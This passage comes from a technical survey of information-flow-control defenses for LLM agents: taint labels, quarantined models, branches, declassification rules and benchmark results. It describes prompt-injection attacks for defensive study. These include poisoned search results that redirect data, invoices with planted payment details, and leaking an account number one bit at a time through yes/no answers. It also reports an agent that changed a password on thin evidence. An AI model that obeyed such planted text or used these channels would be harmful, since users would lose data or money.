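where q ranges over the outcomes and div is the probability that a run doesn't finish. If 2% of runs fail to finish from either state, the difference is at most 0.02. If the monitor always stops the run for one secret and never for the other, the bound is 0.5, and an observer who notices the stop learns one bit. Garby and colleagues proved the theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. It covers every program in LLMbda, including code that the model writes during a run.

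Garby and colleagues also tested an agent written in LLMbda on the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants attacks in the data an agent reads. With the model Qwen3.7-plus and no attack, the agent completed 36 of 48 runs, or 30 if it could not relabel untrusted data as trusted. Across three models, attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had told the agent to pay as a file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file. These are good results for an agent that always enforces labels, but they don't settle the dispute over implicit flow, because AgentDojo scores whether the attacker's task gets done and does not count the bits that leak through the agent's choices. The tools were simulated inside the language, and they leave the handling of real external tools to future work.

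### Estimating flows after the run

Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, give up soundness and estimate which flows took place. Their system, NeuroTaint, audits the log of a finished run for three kinds of flow from a source to a sink:

- **Explicit content propagation:** content from the source appears in the call's arguments, perhaps reworded.
- **Implicit control influence:** the source changes the agent's decision to make the call, but its content does not appear in the arguments.
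- **Asynchronous provenance reuse:** the data passes through stored memory or another session before it reaches the sink. Such a flow can be explicit or implicit.

At each sink, NeuroTaint starts by comparing text. It looks for a unique marker that it added to the source during the run, then for shared strings, then for similar meaning. If it finds no match, it uses a language model to predict whether the agent would have made the same call if the source had contained something neutral.

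Implicit influence and explicit flow can overlap. In Cai and colleagues' main example of implicit influence, a poisoned search result contains an instruction to send all results to a certain web address before running any code, and the agent complies. The agent's call contains the attacker's address, copied from the search result, which is an explicit flow, even though Cai and colleagues describe such attacks as leaving no trace of the data at the sink.

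Cai and colleagues built a benchmark, TaintBench, with 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. The source is meant to reach or influence the sink in only half of them, though the agent may use both in the other half. NeuroTaint had an F1 score of 0.928, against 0.522 for a baseline they call FIDES. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of real flows that the detector finds).

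The baseline's score is suspiciously low. A detector that flagged every scenario would have a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.667. In the FIDES loop, every call the model proposes after reading untrusted text inherits the untrusted label, even if the call copies none of that text. The loop should catch essentially all implicit flows within a session, as long as the source is labeled correctly, but the baseline caught only 17 of 40. Cai and colleagues describe the baseline as looking for paths from source tools to sink tools, and they mention no context label. It also raised no alarms on four of the frameworks, which looks more like a setup problem than a weakness of labels.

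A faithful version of FIDES would probably score near 0.667, since it would also flag most of the harmless scenarios. NeuroTaint would still score far higher, but the two systems detect different things. FIDES has to decide before the call runs, so it checks whether untrusted text could have influenced the call. TaintBench tests whether the text actually influenced it, so sound tracking will always look imprecise on such a test.

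NeuroTaint's own score also calls for some caution. Only 14 of the 200 harmless scenarios test output that merely resembles the source in topic, and NeuroTaint raised false alarms in all 14. Real agents often write about the same subject as the pages they read, so false alarms could be more common in practice. NeuroTaint also normally reports a match in meaning at a similarity of 0.60, but the threshold is 0.95 for what Cai and colleagues call "safe-control policies". If those policies apply to the harmless scenarios, the detector was harder to trigger in the scenarios where an alarm would count as an error. The scenarios are also fixed, so the score doesn't measure how well NeuroTaint would do against attackers who word their text to stay below its thresholds.

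In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 71 works on recording what agents do and found no benchmark that evaluates the complete chain of provenance. They also distinguish what influenced an action from what supports it. A false memory, for example, can cause an action without supporting it. Security labels deal only with influence. The email to the boss can be labeled untrusted even if the page didn't choose the address, and a trusted label wouldn't guarantee that the address was right.

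An audit after the run cannot stop an email that has already been sent, but it can help an investigator find the page that caused it. The audit added only about a quarter of a second per run in these tests.

### Labels in stored memory

A context label lasts only as long as its conversation. If an agent saves a note and reads it a week later in a new conversation, the note has no label unless some component has stored one with it. FIDES handles this in theory, because its loop labels whatever a tool writes. A working system also has to save those labels and keep them attached to the data, even if the agent's memory is an ordinary database with no place for them. In TaintBench's 30 scenarios that cross sessions or agents, NeuroTaint, which saves labels as metadata and reloads them with the data, found 28 flows, while the baseline found 5.

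Malicious content saved during one task can affect a later one. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, describe a user who asks an agent on Monday to fetch an invoice and remember its details. An attacker has planted an instruction and a false account number in the invoice. On Tuesday, the user tells the agent to pay it. If the model reads the stored invoice, the instruction may change its plan. Even if the plan is what the user wanted, the false account number can divert the money.

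Their system, SPA, stores each result in three parts: the value, its label and a description for the model that plans the agent's work. The description gives the value's format, what it means, why it was produced and which request it came from. The planning model writes the meaning and the reason before any tool runs, so the invoice can't affect them. On Tuesday, the model sees the description but not the invoice, and writes a complete plan to retrieve the stored invoice and pay the account it names.

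A checker then goes through the plan before any step runs. It gives the retrieved value its stored label joined with the program-counter label. If the plan contains a condition, the checker applies the condition's label to both branches, so the label also covers the branch that doesn't run. The account number is untrusted and the payment tool requires trusted input, so the checker rejects the plan, and would do so even if the invoice were genuine.

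Girrens and Wang measured the effect of label checks by splitting AgentDojo's 97 tasks into sequences of two to five requests. Stored values were hidden from the planning model, but with label checks on, later plans still retrieved the right kind of stored result in 89.9% of the cases where one existed. When there was no attack, the checks reduced the share of tasks completed from 62.5% to 35.3%, mostly because plans used untrusted tool output in actions that required trusted input.

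The security benefit was too small to measure. Attacks succeeded in 0.3% of runs without the label checks and 0.2% with them, and two of the remaining successes were runs in which SPA had already rejected the plan. Even when the planning model could see stored values and there were no label checks, only 0.6% of attacks succeeded. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that the attack they used is a weak test of delayed injection. Their experiment therefore gives a good estimate of the drawbacks of strict labels in stored memory, but little evidence of how many delayed attacks the labels would stop.

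Stored labels can also go out of date. If an employee loses access to a document on Tuesday, a list of readers saved on Monday still includes that person. GitHub's late lookup of readers avoids this problem. Integrity labels are harder to correct. If a maintainer discovers that someone hijacked their account on Monday, the agent's memory still labels Monday's text as trusted, along with any notes the agent based on it. Finding those notes requires a record of each note's sources, which a simple trusted label doesn't include.

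## Label creep and how designs contain it

A context label that can only become stricter is safe, but each untrusted or secret item the agent reads can reduce what the agent is allowed to do. Sabelfeld and Myers (2003), in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, describe the same problem in ordinary programs and call it label creep. Labels rise as a program runs, until its results carry labels too restrictive for their intended use.

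The cause is implicit flow. After a secret `if`, a monitor that tracks a single run can't safely lower the program-counter label for the rest of the run, because it can't detect what the skipped branch would have changed. The US Department of Defense once prescribed run-time labels for secure systems, but Sabelfeld and Myers report that these labels proved too restrictive for general use. Later researchers avoided this problem by analyzing programs before running them. A compiler can examine both branches, confirm that neither changes anything public, and restore the earlier label after the `if`, since the code there runs whatever the secret is.

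When an agent picks its next action by querying a model, a compiler has nothing to analyze, so the agent's monitor is in the same position as the early systems. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls the end state "label explosion", in which every piece of data carries every label, so the labels no longer distinguish anything.

### One read, three refusals

Suppose Alex asks an agent to check that Friday evening is free, get directions from a restaurant's website, add the dinner to the calendar, invite Priya by email and pay a $50 deposit to a saved payee. Alex's request contains every detail that the last three calls need, and nobody else can edit the calendar. The policy is the one from the basic FIDES loop, which allows a consequential call only if the choice of tool and all the arguments are trusted. Assume that the monitor reports each refusal and lets the agent carry on. For integrity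 alone, the task goes like this:

| Call | Context label when the model proposes it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the calendar | trusted | allowed |
| 2. Fetch the directions | trusted | allowed |
| 3. Add the dinner to the calendar | untrusted | refused |
| 4. Email Priya | untrusted | refused |
| 5. Pay the deposit | untrusted | refused |

Calls 3 to 5 need nothing from the website, but they inherit its label anyway.

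As in the mailbox example, the order of calls matters. If the agent had fetched the directions last, all five calls would have passed. APPA gives the agent a chance to postpone such a read. Before a call runs, APPA's monitor calculates the context label that would result, and if the label would tighten, the agent must explicitly accept the change or find another route. The same calculation catches tools that read and send in a single call. One test task in Kravchenko and colleagues' paper includes a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it. A monitor that checked only the context label as it stood before the call would allow the email.

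A call that fails under the current context label will still fail after the agent reads more data. Let ℓ be the context label and r the most restrictive label that the call accepts, so that the call passes if ℓ ⊑ r. Reading something with label m changes the context label to ℓ ⊔ m, which is at least as restrictive as ℓ, so if ℓ ⊔ m ⊑ r held, ℓ ⊑ r would hold too. Kravchenko and colleagues prove this result for minimum trust levels and for recipient checks, with the list of recipients held fixed. The payment would stay blocked even if Alex's agent later found the same directions in a trusted document.

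In APPA, only three things can then unblock the call: an approval for that one call, a trusted transformation of the data (such as removing secrets), or a cast that supplies a missing label. The alternative is to prevent the label from tightening.

### Hiding untrusted text in variables

The context label tightens when the model reads something, so the most direct remedy is to keep the model from reading it. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing the work between a main model, which plans and calls tools, and a quarantined model, which reads untrusted text and has no tools. The main model never sees the untrusted text. It refers to the text only by a variable name, and ordinary software fills in the contents when a tool needs them.

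The full version of FIDES uses this pattern but hides only what would tighten the context label. When a tool returns a result, the software checks the label of each part. If the label is no more restrictive than the context label, the main model sees that part. Otherwise, the software stores the part and its label under a new variable name, which leaves the context label unchanged. In a list of emails, for example, the main model might see the dates but only variable names in place of the subjects and bodies.

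Costa and colleagues work through a request to read the top three emails and send them to someone on Slack, a workplace chat service. In the basic loop, the whole call would be untrusted. With variables, the plan is:

```
emails = read_emails(3)
send_message(to="Priya", message=emails)
```

No untrusted text reached the main model before it chose the tool and the recipient, so both are trusted. Only the message is untrusted, and a policy can allow that.

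If the user wants a summary instead, some model has to read the emails, and this is the quarantined model's job:

```
emails = read_emails(3)
summary = ask_quarantined("Summarize these", emails)
send_message(to="Priya", message=summary)
```

The summary's label is the join of the context label and the emails' labels, and the summary goes into a variable that the main model doesn't open. If one email contains an instruction to forward the mailbox to an attacker, the quarantined model can't carry it out because it has no tool for forwarding mail. The email can still spoil the summary, for example by causing the quarantined model to return an empty one.

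Both plans need a policy that can apply different rules to different arguments of the same tool. The rule that blocked Alex's dinner would block them too, because the message is untrusted. Someone has to decide, for each tool, which arguments may contain untrusted data, and researchers disagree even about the body of a message. Costa and colleagues accept an untrusted body for this task. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RTBAS*, would want the user to confirm before an agent posts a summary of an untrusted website to a trusted channel, because the summary could carry the injection to the next reader or that reader's agent.

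Hiding also makes tasks harder for the main model. On AgentDojo's office tasks, it lowered GPT-4o's completion rate from 75.0% to 63.5% when no policy was enforced, but raised it from 37.0% to 59.0% when the policy was enforced. Costa and colleagues attribute some failures to GPT-4o confusing variable names. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 handled the variables better.

These designs can still sharply reduce the number of tasks newer models complete. Kravchenko and colleagues tested the FIDES features of Microsoft's Agent Framework on AgentThreatBench, a set of 24 tasks with attacks built in. With ordinary prompts, adding automatic hiding and a quarantined model to plain label checks cut task completion from 55.8% to 26.7% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 70.8% to 40.0% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, but only from 72.5% to 65.8% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. They wrote the policies themselves and were testing a rival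 to their own design, so a team that knew the framework better might have seen smaller drops.

### When the next action depends on the text

Hiding works as long as the agent can decide what to do without knowing what the hidden text says. Costa and colleagues define this condition formally. Let D be the set of states the user's data might be in, and let ⟦t⟧(d) be the set of action sequences that complete task t from state d, leaving out queries to the model. The task is data-independent if

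⋂ ⟦t⟧(d) ≠ ∅, taken over all d in D,

which means that at least one sequence of actions works whatever the data turns out to be. Otherwise, the task is data-dependent. Sending the top three emails is data-independent, since the same two calls work for any mailbox. (For the definition to fit this example, a call has to count as the same call whatever its variables contain.)

A request to do the tasks due today in a to-do list is data-dependent. If today's items are a payment and an email, the agent needs different tools than if they are two phone calls, so it cannot plan its tool calls before reading the list. The quarantined model can read the items but has no tools to carry them out. The main model can open the variable that holds the list, but its context then takes on the list's label. If the list is untrusted, the agent is no longer allowed to pay or send anything.

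A to-do list doesn't need to be hidden from the main model if only the user can write to it, but it becomes untrusted once the agent adds someone else's text. Willison's proposal opens with a request to update a to-do list with the action items from Julia's latest email. Hiding handles that request well, because the quarantined model can extract the items into a variable and the main model can pass the variable to the to-do app. But the list now contains Julia's text, so the main model can no longer read it, and the agent cannot answer when the user asks for today's tasks the next morning.

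Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's 97 tasks by this criterion. Their percentages work out to 26 tasks that need only variables, 51 that also need a quarantined model, and 20 that are data-dependent. Most of those 20 are in the banking and Slack suites, where they make up over two-fifths of the tasks. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Prompt injections are written to cause the same behavior, and FIDES is meant to block such tasks. Data-dependent tasks could make up a higher proportion of longer jobs, since AgentDojo's tasks are short and have a single goal.

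Hiding data can also lead an agent to act on too little information. In one banking task, the user wanted the password changed if there was a suspicious transaction. The model could see the amounts and dates but not the descriptions. It judged a large transaction suspicious and changed the password without opening the descriptions. The context was still trusted, so the policy allowed the call.

The main model can avoid some of these problems by limiting the answers it gets from the quarantined model. To handle meeting requests, it has the quarantined model check whether the top three emails contain one, and it reads only the yes or no. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the details into a variable, which the main model passes to the calendar tool. The answer still comes from untrusted text, so the plan works only if the policy makes an exception for a single bit. A yes or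 no is not enough for a to-do list. The quarantined model could choose from a list of possible actions, but someone would have to anticipate every action an item might require.

According to *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026), CaMeL has the model write its program before it reads any data, so planted text can't change the program's steps, but this separation also reduces the number of tasks it completes. Willison, who sees CaMeL as addressing a flaw in the two-model pattern, says it also checks the inputs and outputs of each step to make sure that data goes only where it should.

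### Estimating which inputs mattered

A different approach lets the model read everything, then works out which inputs the answer needed and drops the labels of the rest. *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an agent that looks up the population of New York City. A trusted source gives 8.4 million and an untrusted one gives about 8 million. The agent answers 8.4 million. Joining the two sources' labels would mark this answer as untrusted, even though the trusted source alone would have been enough to produce it.

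Their method has four steps:

1. Run the model on the request and the full set of documents, C, to get an answer y.
2. For each label L′ less restrictive than the join, keep only the documents whose labels are at most as restrictive as L′, and call this set C′. Accept L′ if U(y, C) − U(y, C′) ≤ λ. Here U is the negative of perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the model finds a text, and λ is the loss that the system will tolerate.
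3. Pick an accepted label and run the model again on C′ alone.
4. Return the new answer with the label L′ and discard y.

An attacker may be able to influence the estimate in step 2, but steps 3 and 4 still make the method safe. The model produces the second answer without seeing the excluded documents, so it can't copy their text or follow their instructions, however bad the estimate was.

Siddiqui and colleagues report that their method finds the exact label in at least 75% of cases, but their detailed results, from Meta's Llama 2 models, include lower rates. The rate was 86% on synthetic personal records. On pairs of trusted and untrusted news articles, it was 73% to 75% when the search always found the relevant articles and about 64% with a realistic search.

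Exact matches are also a poor measure of the benefit. For the news questions, the plain join was too restrictive in only 647 of 3,465 cases, so a system that never loosened a label would have been exactly right 81% of the time. In those 647 cases, the method loosened the label 57% of the time with the smaller Llama 2 model and 39% with the larger one. In roughly a fifth of the cases where it loosened a label, it left out a source that the answer needed.

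RTBAS applies the same idea at every step of the agent loop. Before each query, a screener picks out the parts of the conversation that the next step seems to need. The system joins their labels, blanks out everything with a more restrictive label and queries the model. If the resulting call violates the policy, the system asks the user to confirm it. For example, a user might ask the agent to find a cake recipe and buy any special ingredients. The shopping list has to come from an untrusted website, so the system asks the user to confirm the purchase.

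Zhong and colleagues built two screeners. One uses a language model to judge which parts of the conversation matter. The other runs a small open model over the conversation, measures the model's attention to each part as it produces the output, and feeds these measurements to a classifier. They trained the classifier on 40 test cases from AgentDojo and then tested the whole system on the same benchmark, so the classifier may do worse on unfamiliar tasks.

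With either system, an attacker who fools the estimate can make the agent less useful but can't get it to act on planted text under a trusted label. If the estimate misses a source that the step needed, the model doesn't see that source, and the task may fail. Including an unneeded source makes the label too strict, so the user gets an unnecessary question or refusal. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can cause this second error by planting distracting text that keeps the label from loosening.

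This protection comes entirely from withholding the text. If a system loosened labels based on an estimate of influence but still showed the model everything, an attack would succeed whenever it steered the model and the estimate missed it. The same applies to other ways of estimating influence. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests attaching degrees of influence to outputs, changing inputs to see how the agent's actions change, or tracing influence through the model's internal computations. More accurate estimates would reduce needless refusals, but a monitor could rely on them for security only if it also withheld from the model any text they ruled out as an influence.

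A small leak remains even then. The estimate depends on all the documents, including those later excluded, so the choice of label is an implicit flow that the answer's label doesn't cover. If data is either trusted or untrusted, this choice can reveal up to one bit per step.

The screeners save users some effort. Zhong and colleagues wrote 37 tasks involving private data such as card numbers and addresses. The language-model screener led to needless confirmations in 3 tasks, compared with 11 for a system that asks about every call. But in 4 tasks, it silently withheld private data that the agent had a legitimate reason to use. The attention screener identified exactly which kinds of private data had flowed into a call 57.3% of the time, barely better than the 56.7% achieved by assuming that all of them had. Each screener roughly doubled the time and cost of a task.

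Estimates of influence can't help when the untrusted text determines the action. On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, which often involve reading a website and acting on it, RTBAS completed only 22% or 33% of tasks, depending on the screener, with no attack under way and nobody to confirm calls. The to-do list has the same problem, because the agent's next actions depend on its items.

### Reading in a separate branch

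In a data-dependent task, a model has to read the untrusted text and decide what to do. APPA lets the agent do this in a temporary branch, much like a fork in LLMbda. The branch starts with a copy of the conversation and its context label, and only the branch's label tightens as it reads. When the branch finishes, the agent can discard it, accept a result along with that result's label, or accept a result in a restricted format fixed in the main conversation before the branch read anything. The format may include yes-or-no values, numbers within set limits and choices from a fixed list, but no free text.

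The branch has to inherit the context label. If it started with the least restrictive label, an agent that had read a secret could open a branch, which would have a copy of the secret, and send the secret from there.

Kravchenko and colleagues describe a support agent that reads a public issue tracker and updates an internal database. If it read the tracker in its main conversation, it could no longer write to the database, so it opens a branch and asks for a ticket number, a severity and the affected component. The branch reads the page, including any planted instructions, and returns the three values. The main conversation never contains the page's text, and its label stays the same if the operator has decided to allow such values to be treated as trusted.

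The format limits how much information the page can convey, but doesn't ensure that the information is true. A hostile page can still get a trivial bug rated as critical. With 100,000 possible ticket numbers, four severities and eight components, the answer can carry about 22 bits, which may be enough to direct the agent to the wrong customer's record. Discarding a branch doesn't undo actions it has already taken, such as sending an email. However, APPA records those actions in a log that all branches share, so a rule against repeating an action still applies.

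Sabelfeld and Myers point out that in ordinary programs, lowering a label when a procedure returns can leak information through an implicit flow. Branches carry the same risk. APPA limits the leak by labeling or restricting what a branch returns. The time a branch takes can still depend on what it read, and Kravchenko and colleagues exclude timing from their guarantees.

The tests of APPA covered 24 tasks from AgentThreatBench and a new set of 20 longer office tasks called Bench-Corp. Three models attempted each task five times with ordinary prompts and five times with prompts that encouraged them to follow embedded instructions. No attack succeeded in the 1,320 runs with APPA, while attacks on comparable agents without it succeeded in 30.0% to 39.5% of Bench-Corp runs. The agents with APPA completed 64.2% to 76.7% of the AgentThreatBench tasks and 87% to 91% of the Bench-Corp tasks, depending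 on the model and prompt. If the 1,320 runs were independent, zero successes would put the true attack success rate below about 0.23% with 95% confidence, but the runs repeat only 44 tasks, so the uncertainty is larger.

Kravchenko and colleagues also removed parts of APPA to measure what each contributed. With GPT-5.6 Luna on Bench-Corp, the full APPA system completed 88% of tasks. Completion fell to 56.5% without branches, and fell further, to 35.0%, without the advice that tells the agent how to resolve a refusal. No attack succeeded with either part removed. Branches therefore recover a lot of work that label creep would otherwise block, at least on tasks that the designers chose to test recovery.

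Zhou and colleagues get a similar effect from a programming language. In their system, ELBA, the agent acts by writing Haskell programs, and ELBA rejects any that don't fit the types the developer set. The types force every action through a library called LIO, which tracks a label for the running code and checks it before each action with an effect. A program can start a subagent inside a block called `toLabeled`. The subagent's label tightens as the subagent reads, but the main agent keeps its own label and gets back a labeled result, which it can pass to a tool without opening.

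The quarantined model in the two-model pattern has no tools, but an ELBA subagent keeps its tools and loses only the calls forbidden under its current label. In their tests, Zhou and colleagues lowered a subagent's privileges to those of the source it had read. A subagent that read Julia's items in the to-do list could still look things up, draft replies and do whatever the policy allowed Julia to do. It could not pay a bill from the user's account just because an item contained an instruction to do so. The subagent can therefore complete more of a data-dependent task than is possible when the data is hidden, but the actions that matter most still need an exception.

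Zhou and colleagues also tested ELBA more harshly than most defenses are tested. AgentDojo's standard Slack attacks all failed even without a policy, so they simulated a complete failure of the model by replacing a subagent's task with the attacker's instructions whenever it read planted text. Without label policies, up to 42% of these attacks succeeded, depending on the model, but none succeeded in 2,940 runs across four models with the policies in place.

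Under these attacks, the agents completed 40% to 48% of their tasks with the policies on, compared with 67% to 76% with them off. Completion fell partly because the policies also forbid some legitimate actions. Zhou and colleagues argue that such strict checks are still useful when a person supervises the agent, because calls that pass can run without approval and the person reviews only those that fail.

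## Declassification and endorsement

Declassification is a permitted release of data to readers its label excludes. Endorsement is permission to treat untrusted data as trusted for a stated purpose. Agents need both because a strict monitor would otherwise block some ordinary requests.

Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to summarize recent emails about a project and send the summary to the user's manager. If only the sender and recipients may read each email, the summary's label may list only the user as a permitted reader. The monitor then blocks the agent from sending it to the manager. Integrity labels cause a similar problem for a programmer who asks an agent to connect a program to an online weather service. The agent has to read the service's documentation and follow it, but reading it makes the context untrusted, so the agent can't run the code it then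 writes.

The summary needs declassification and the documentation needs endorsement. Both are exceptions to the label rules, so an attacker who can trigger one does not have to defeat the labels. The mechanisms are decades old, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls authorizing such exceptions securely a longstanding challenge.

### What, who, where and when

Ordinary software makes exceptions too. A login page that rejects a password reveals that the guess was wrong, and a payroll report may reveal an average salary. Sabelfeld and Sands, in *Declassification*, sort the rules for such releases by four questions, which also apply to the defenses for agents:

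| Question | Example from ordinary software | Example from agent defenses |
|---|---|---|
| What may the system release? | the average salary but no single salary | a yes-or-no answer about an email, or a text with its secrets removed |
| Who controls the release? | the owner of the data | the user, an approver, or a model that has read nothing untrusted |
| Where may the release happen? | one marked line of the program | the check before a tool call |
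| When may it happen? | after the customer has paid | after the log shows a completed review |

The same questions apply to endorsement. For example, a rule about when to endorse data might let a program trust a file only after verifying its signature.

A declassification rule that covers only one aspect of a release can leave a large gap. Sabelfeld and Sands describe a shop that may release, for its logs, at most four digits of a credit card number per purchase. The rule limits what the shop releases but not who chooses the digits, so an attacker who can choose them can collect all sixteen in four purchases.

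Attackers can also abuse a release by changing the data that goes into it, which researchers call laundering. Sabelfeld and Myers's *A Model for Delimited Information Release* gives the example of a program that may publish the average of two salaries. If the program first overwrites the second salary with a copy of the first, the "average" it publishes is the first person's exact salary.

Their remedy, delimited release, defines the permitted facts by their values when the program starts. The program must produce the same public output from any two starting states that have the same public data and the same value for every permitted fact. Salaries of 2 and 3 have the same average as salaries of 3 and 2, but the laundering program publishes 2 in one case and 3 in the other, so it fails the test.

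### Robust declassification

Zdancewic and Myers (2001), in *Robust Declassification*, proposed a rule about who controls the release. An attacker must not be able to influence whether the system releases information or what it releases. Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, illustrate the rule with a program much like this one, where `z` is secret and `y` is public:

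```
if x: y = declassify(z)
```

An attacker who can set `x` decides whether the release happens, and one who can copy a different secret into `z` decides which secret is released. If the attacker can change neither variable, the declassification is robust, although it still reveals `z`.

To state this exactly, let O(s, a) be everything the attacker observes when the system starts in state s and the attacker carries out attack a. Let a₀ be the "attack" of merely watching. The system is robust if, for every attack a and any two states s₁ and s₂ that differ only in their secrets,

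O(s₁, a₀) = O(s₂, a₀) implies O(s₁, a) = O(s₂, a).

An active attacker therefore learns no more than a passive one, so a reviewer only needs to study what the system releases when nobody interferes.

In the manager example, an outsider who only watches learns nothing about the summary. If the outsider can send an email that redirects the summary, the release is not robust. The basic FIDES policy would block the redirected summary, but it would also block the legitimate one if any of the emails came from an untrusted sender.

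Myers and colleagues found robustness too strict for many ordinary systems as well. A password check can't be robust, for instance, because the visitor's guess is untrusted and determines what the visitor learns. They therefore added an endorsement operation and a weaker guarantee, qualified robustness, which lets untrusted data affect releases in limited ways. The system's designer must decide which data to endorse, and the guarantee doesn't show whether that decision was wise.

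### Microsoft's policy for Teams messages

Microsoft published a policy for posting to Teams channels that it describes as robust declassification. Let R be the set of people who may read the text, according to its label, and let M be the members of the channel, which the policy engine looks up on the server. The policy works as follows:

1. If the context label is trusted, allow the call.
2. Otherwise, if every member of M is in R, allow the call.
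3. Otherwise, ask the user, and list the members of M who are missing from R.

A last clause refuses the call if the engine can't work out who is missing, for example because the lookup fails.

Suppose the agent has read an untrusted web page and wants to post a message to a channel, but only Alex and Priya may read the message. If they are the channel's only members, the agent posts it. If Marco is also a member, the agent must ask Alex first. If the agent had not read the page, its context would be trusted, and it would post the message to the channel with Marco in it without asking Alex.

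Costa and colleagues justify that last outcome by arguing that one can assume a release from a trusted context is intentional. The trusted label is good evidence that no attacker caused the release, but the model may still have made a mistake. If the company labels mail from colleagues as trusted, the agent in the mailbox example still has a trusted context after reading both messages, and the Teams policy would let it post the sales figures to a channel that Marco reads. Sabelfeld and Sands point out that robust declassification accepts any leak that an attacker can't affect. A company that worries about mistakes by the agent needs to apply the check on readers in trusted contexts too.

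The policy also ignores the integrity label of the text itself, which matters when the main model works with hidden variables. Suppose Alex asks the agent to post a summary of ten emails to a channel. The quarantined model writes the summary into a variable, and the main model posts it without reading it, so the context stays trusted. One of the emails, planted by a member of the channel, contains an instruction to include a password from another email. The policy allows the post even though the attacker has chosen what the agent releases. This release isn't robust by Zdancewic and Myers's definition. The policy could close the gap by requiring a trusted label on the text before it skips the check on readers, but Alex would then have to answer more questions.

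Clause 2 protects only confidentiality. A planted instruction can make the agent post a false payment notice to the finance team if everyone on the team is allowed to read the text. Nobody learns anything forbidden, so a rule about declassification does not stop it.

### Release by capacity

FIDES offers another basis for exceptions, which is how much information an answer can carry. When the main model queries the quarantined model, it can specify the format of the answer. The software enforces the format through constrained decoding, which lets the model produce only tokens that fit. Costa and colleagues then add the format to the answer's label and order the formats by capacity:

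yes or no ⊑ choice from a list ⊑ free text.

A yes-or-no answer extracted from an untrusted email keeps its untrusted label but also carries the mark "yes or no". A policy can allow a consequential action based on data with both marks and still reject one based on untrusted free text.

An answer with n possible values carries at most log₂ n bits:

| Answer | Possible values | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
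| Yes or no | 2 | 1 bit |
| One of three actions | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| One of 1,000 contacts | 1,000 | 9.97 bits |
| 40 yes-or-no answers | 2⁴⁰, about 1.1 trillion | 40 bits |
| Free text | no fixed number | no fixed limit |

Forty yes-or-no answers are therefore enough to transmit any twelve-digit number, since there are only a trillion of those. Four choices among 1,000 contacts are also enough, because 1,000⁴ is a trillion.

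The labels in FIDES don't record this accumulation. The join of two "yes or no" labels is "yes or no", so a value computed from forty answers can have the same label as a value computed from one. Limiting leakage requires adding the capacities together, but a join keeps only the larger of the two.

Sabelfeld and Myers describe an attack of this kind on an electronic wallet. The wallet keeps its balance secret but reveals whether the balance covers a purchase and, if so, deducts the price. An attacker can try a series of prices, each half the last. If the balance is 13, the wallet covers 8, leaving 5, and then 4, leaving 1. It doesn't cover 2, but it covers 1. The covered prices add up to the original balance of 13. Each answer looks harmless, but n answers reveal an n-bit balance.

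Suppose an agent regularly has the quarantined model check whether a batch of emails contains a meeting request, and sends an invitation if the answer is yes. An attacker could send an email telling the quarantined model to answer yes only if the first binary digit of an account number elsewhere in the batch is 1. The attacker learns that digit from whether the agent sends an invitation, and can send more emails to get the other digits. The attack is slow and conspicuous because the account number must appear in every batch and the attacker must see every outcome, but each answer stays within the permitted capacity.

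A monitor could add log₂ n bits to a secret source's running total for every answer with n options, and stop releasing answers when the total reaches a limit. Sabelfeld and Sands warn that limits on the quantity of information released are notoriously hard to enforce in programs with loops. Counting during a run is easier because the monitor can record each answer as it arrives. However, the monitor would have to keep the total between conversations, and it would add the full log₂ n bits even for honest answers.

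Even a strict budget would limit how much leaks, but not which fact. When the main model queries the quarantined model about whether there is a meeting request, a manipulated quarantined model can use its one-bit answer to reveal something else. Delimited release would forbid this, because the output would depend on more than the permitted fact. FIDES can't check whether this rule is followed, because no software can confirm that a language model's output answers the query.

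### How much harm fits in one bit

Costa and colleagues defend the exception for yes-or-no answers by arguing that a Boolean on its own is unlikely to lead to a prompt injection attack. They are right that a single bit can't carry an instruction to forward the mailbox, so the main model never reads the attacker's words. But an attacker may not need to instruct the main model if the model's plan already contains a harmful action.

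Suppose the user asks the agent to pay an invoice if it matches an order. The quarantined model compares the two documents, and the main model pays if the answer is yes. An attacker sends a false invoice for $40,000 with a line telling any model that reads it to answer yes. If the quarantined model obeys, the attacker receives $40,000 by controlling one bit of its output.

If an answer has n options and option i leads to a loss of Lᵢ, an attacker who controls the answer can cause a loss of

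max(L₁, …, Lₙ).

This formula doesn't include the number of bits. A choice among 1,000 harmless reply templates carries about ten bits, ten times as much information as the invoice decision, yet puts nothing at risk. A choice among 1,000 contacts carries the same amount, but if it determines who receives a confidential file, the attacker can pick any of them. A designer should therefore examine the worst option before counting the options.

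Costa and colleagues suggest letting the quarantined model choose among scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply and forwarding an email. This choice carries less than two bits of information, but many injections try to get an email forwarded. Whether forwarding is safe depends on who picks the recipient.

The limit also applies only to the decision. In their plan for meeting requests, one bit determines whether to create an event, but the event's details still come from the email, so the attacker may also choose the guests. The calendar tool needs its own rule for the guest-list argument.

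Kravchenko and colleagues concede that a branch in APPA can also return a value that fits the required format but is false. They add that checking the format does not declassify the value, because even a choice from a short list can leak a secret. An operator who wants more readers to see the value must explicitly allow it, and that decision becomes part of the trusted computing base.

No benchmark result yet shows how well release by capacity works in FIDES. Costa and colleagues left constrained decoding out of the version they tested on AgentDojo because most of the benchmark's tasks didn't need it. Their argument for capacity limits holds for attacks that need to carry a new instruction, but the limits give much less protection when the attacker only has to influence a decision the agent was already going to make.

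### Rulings and sanitizers

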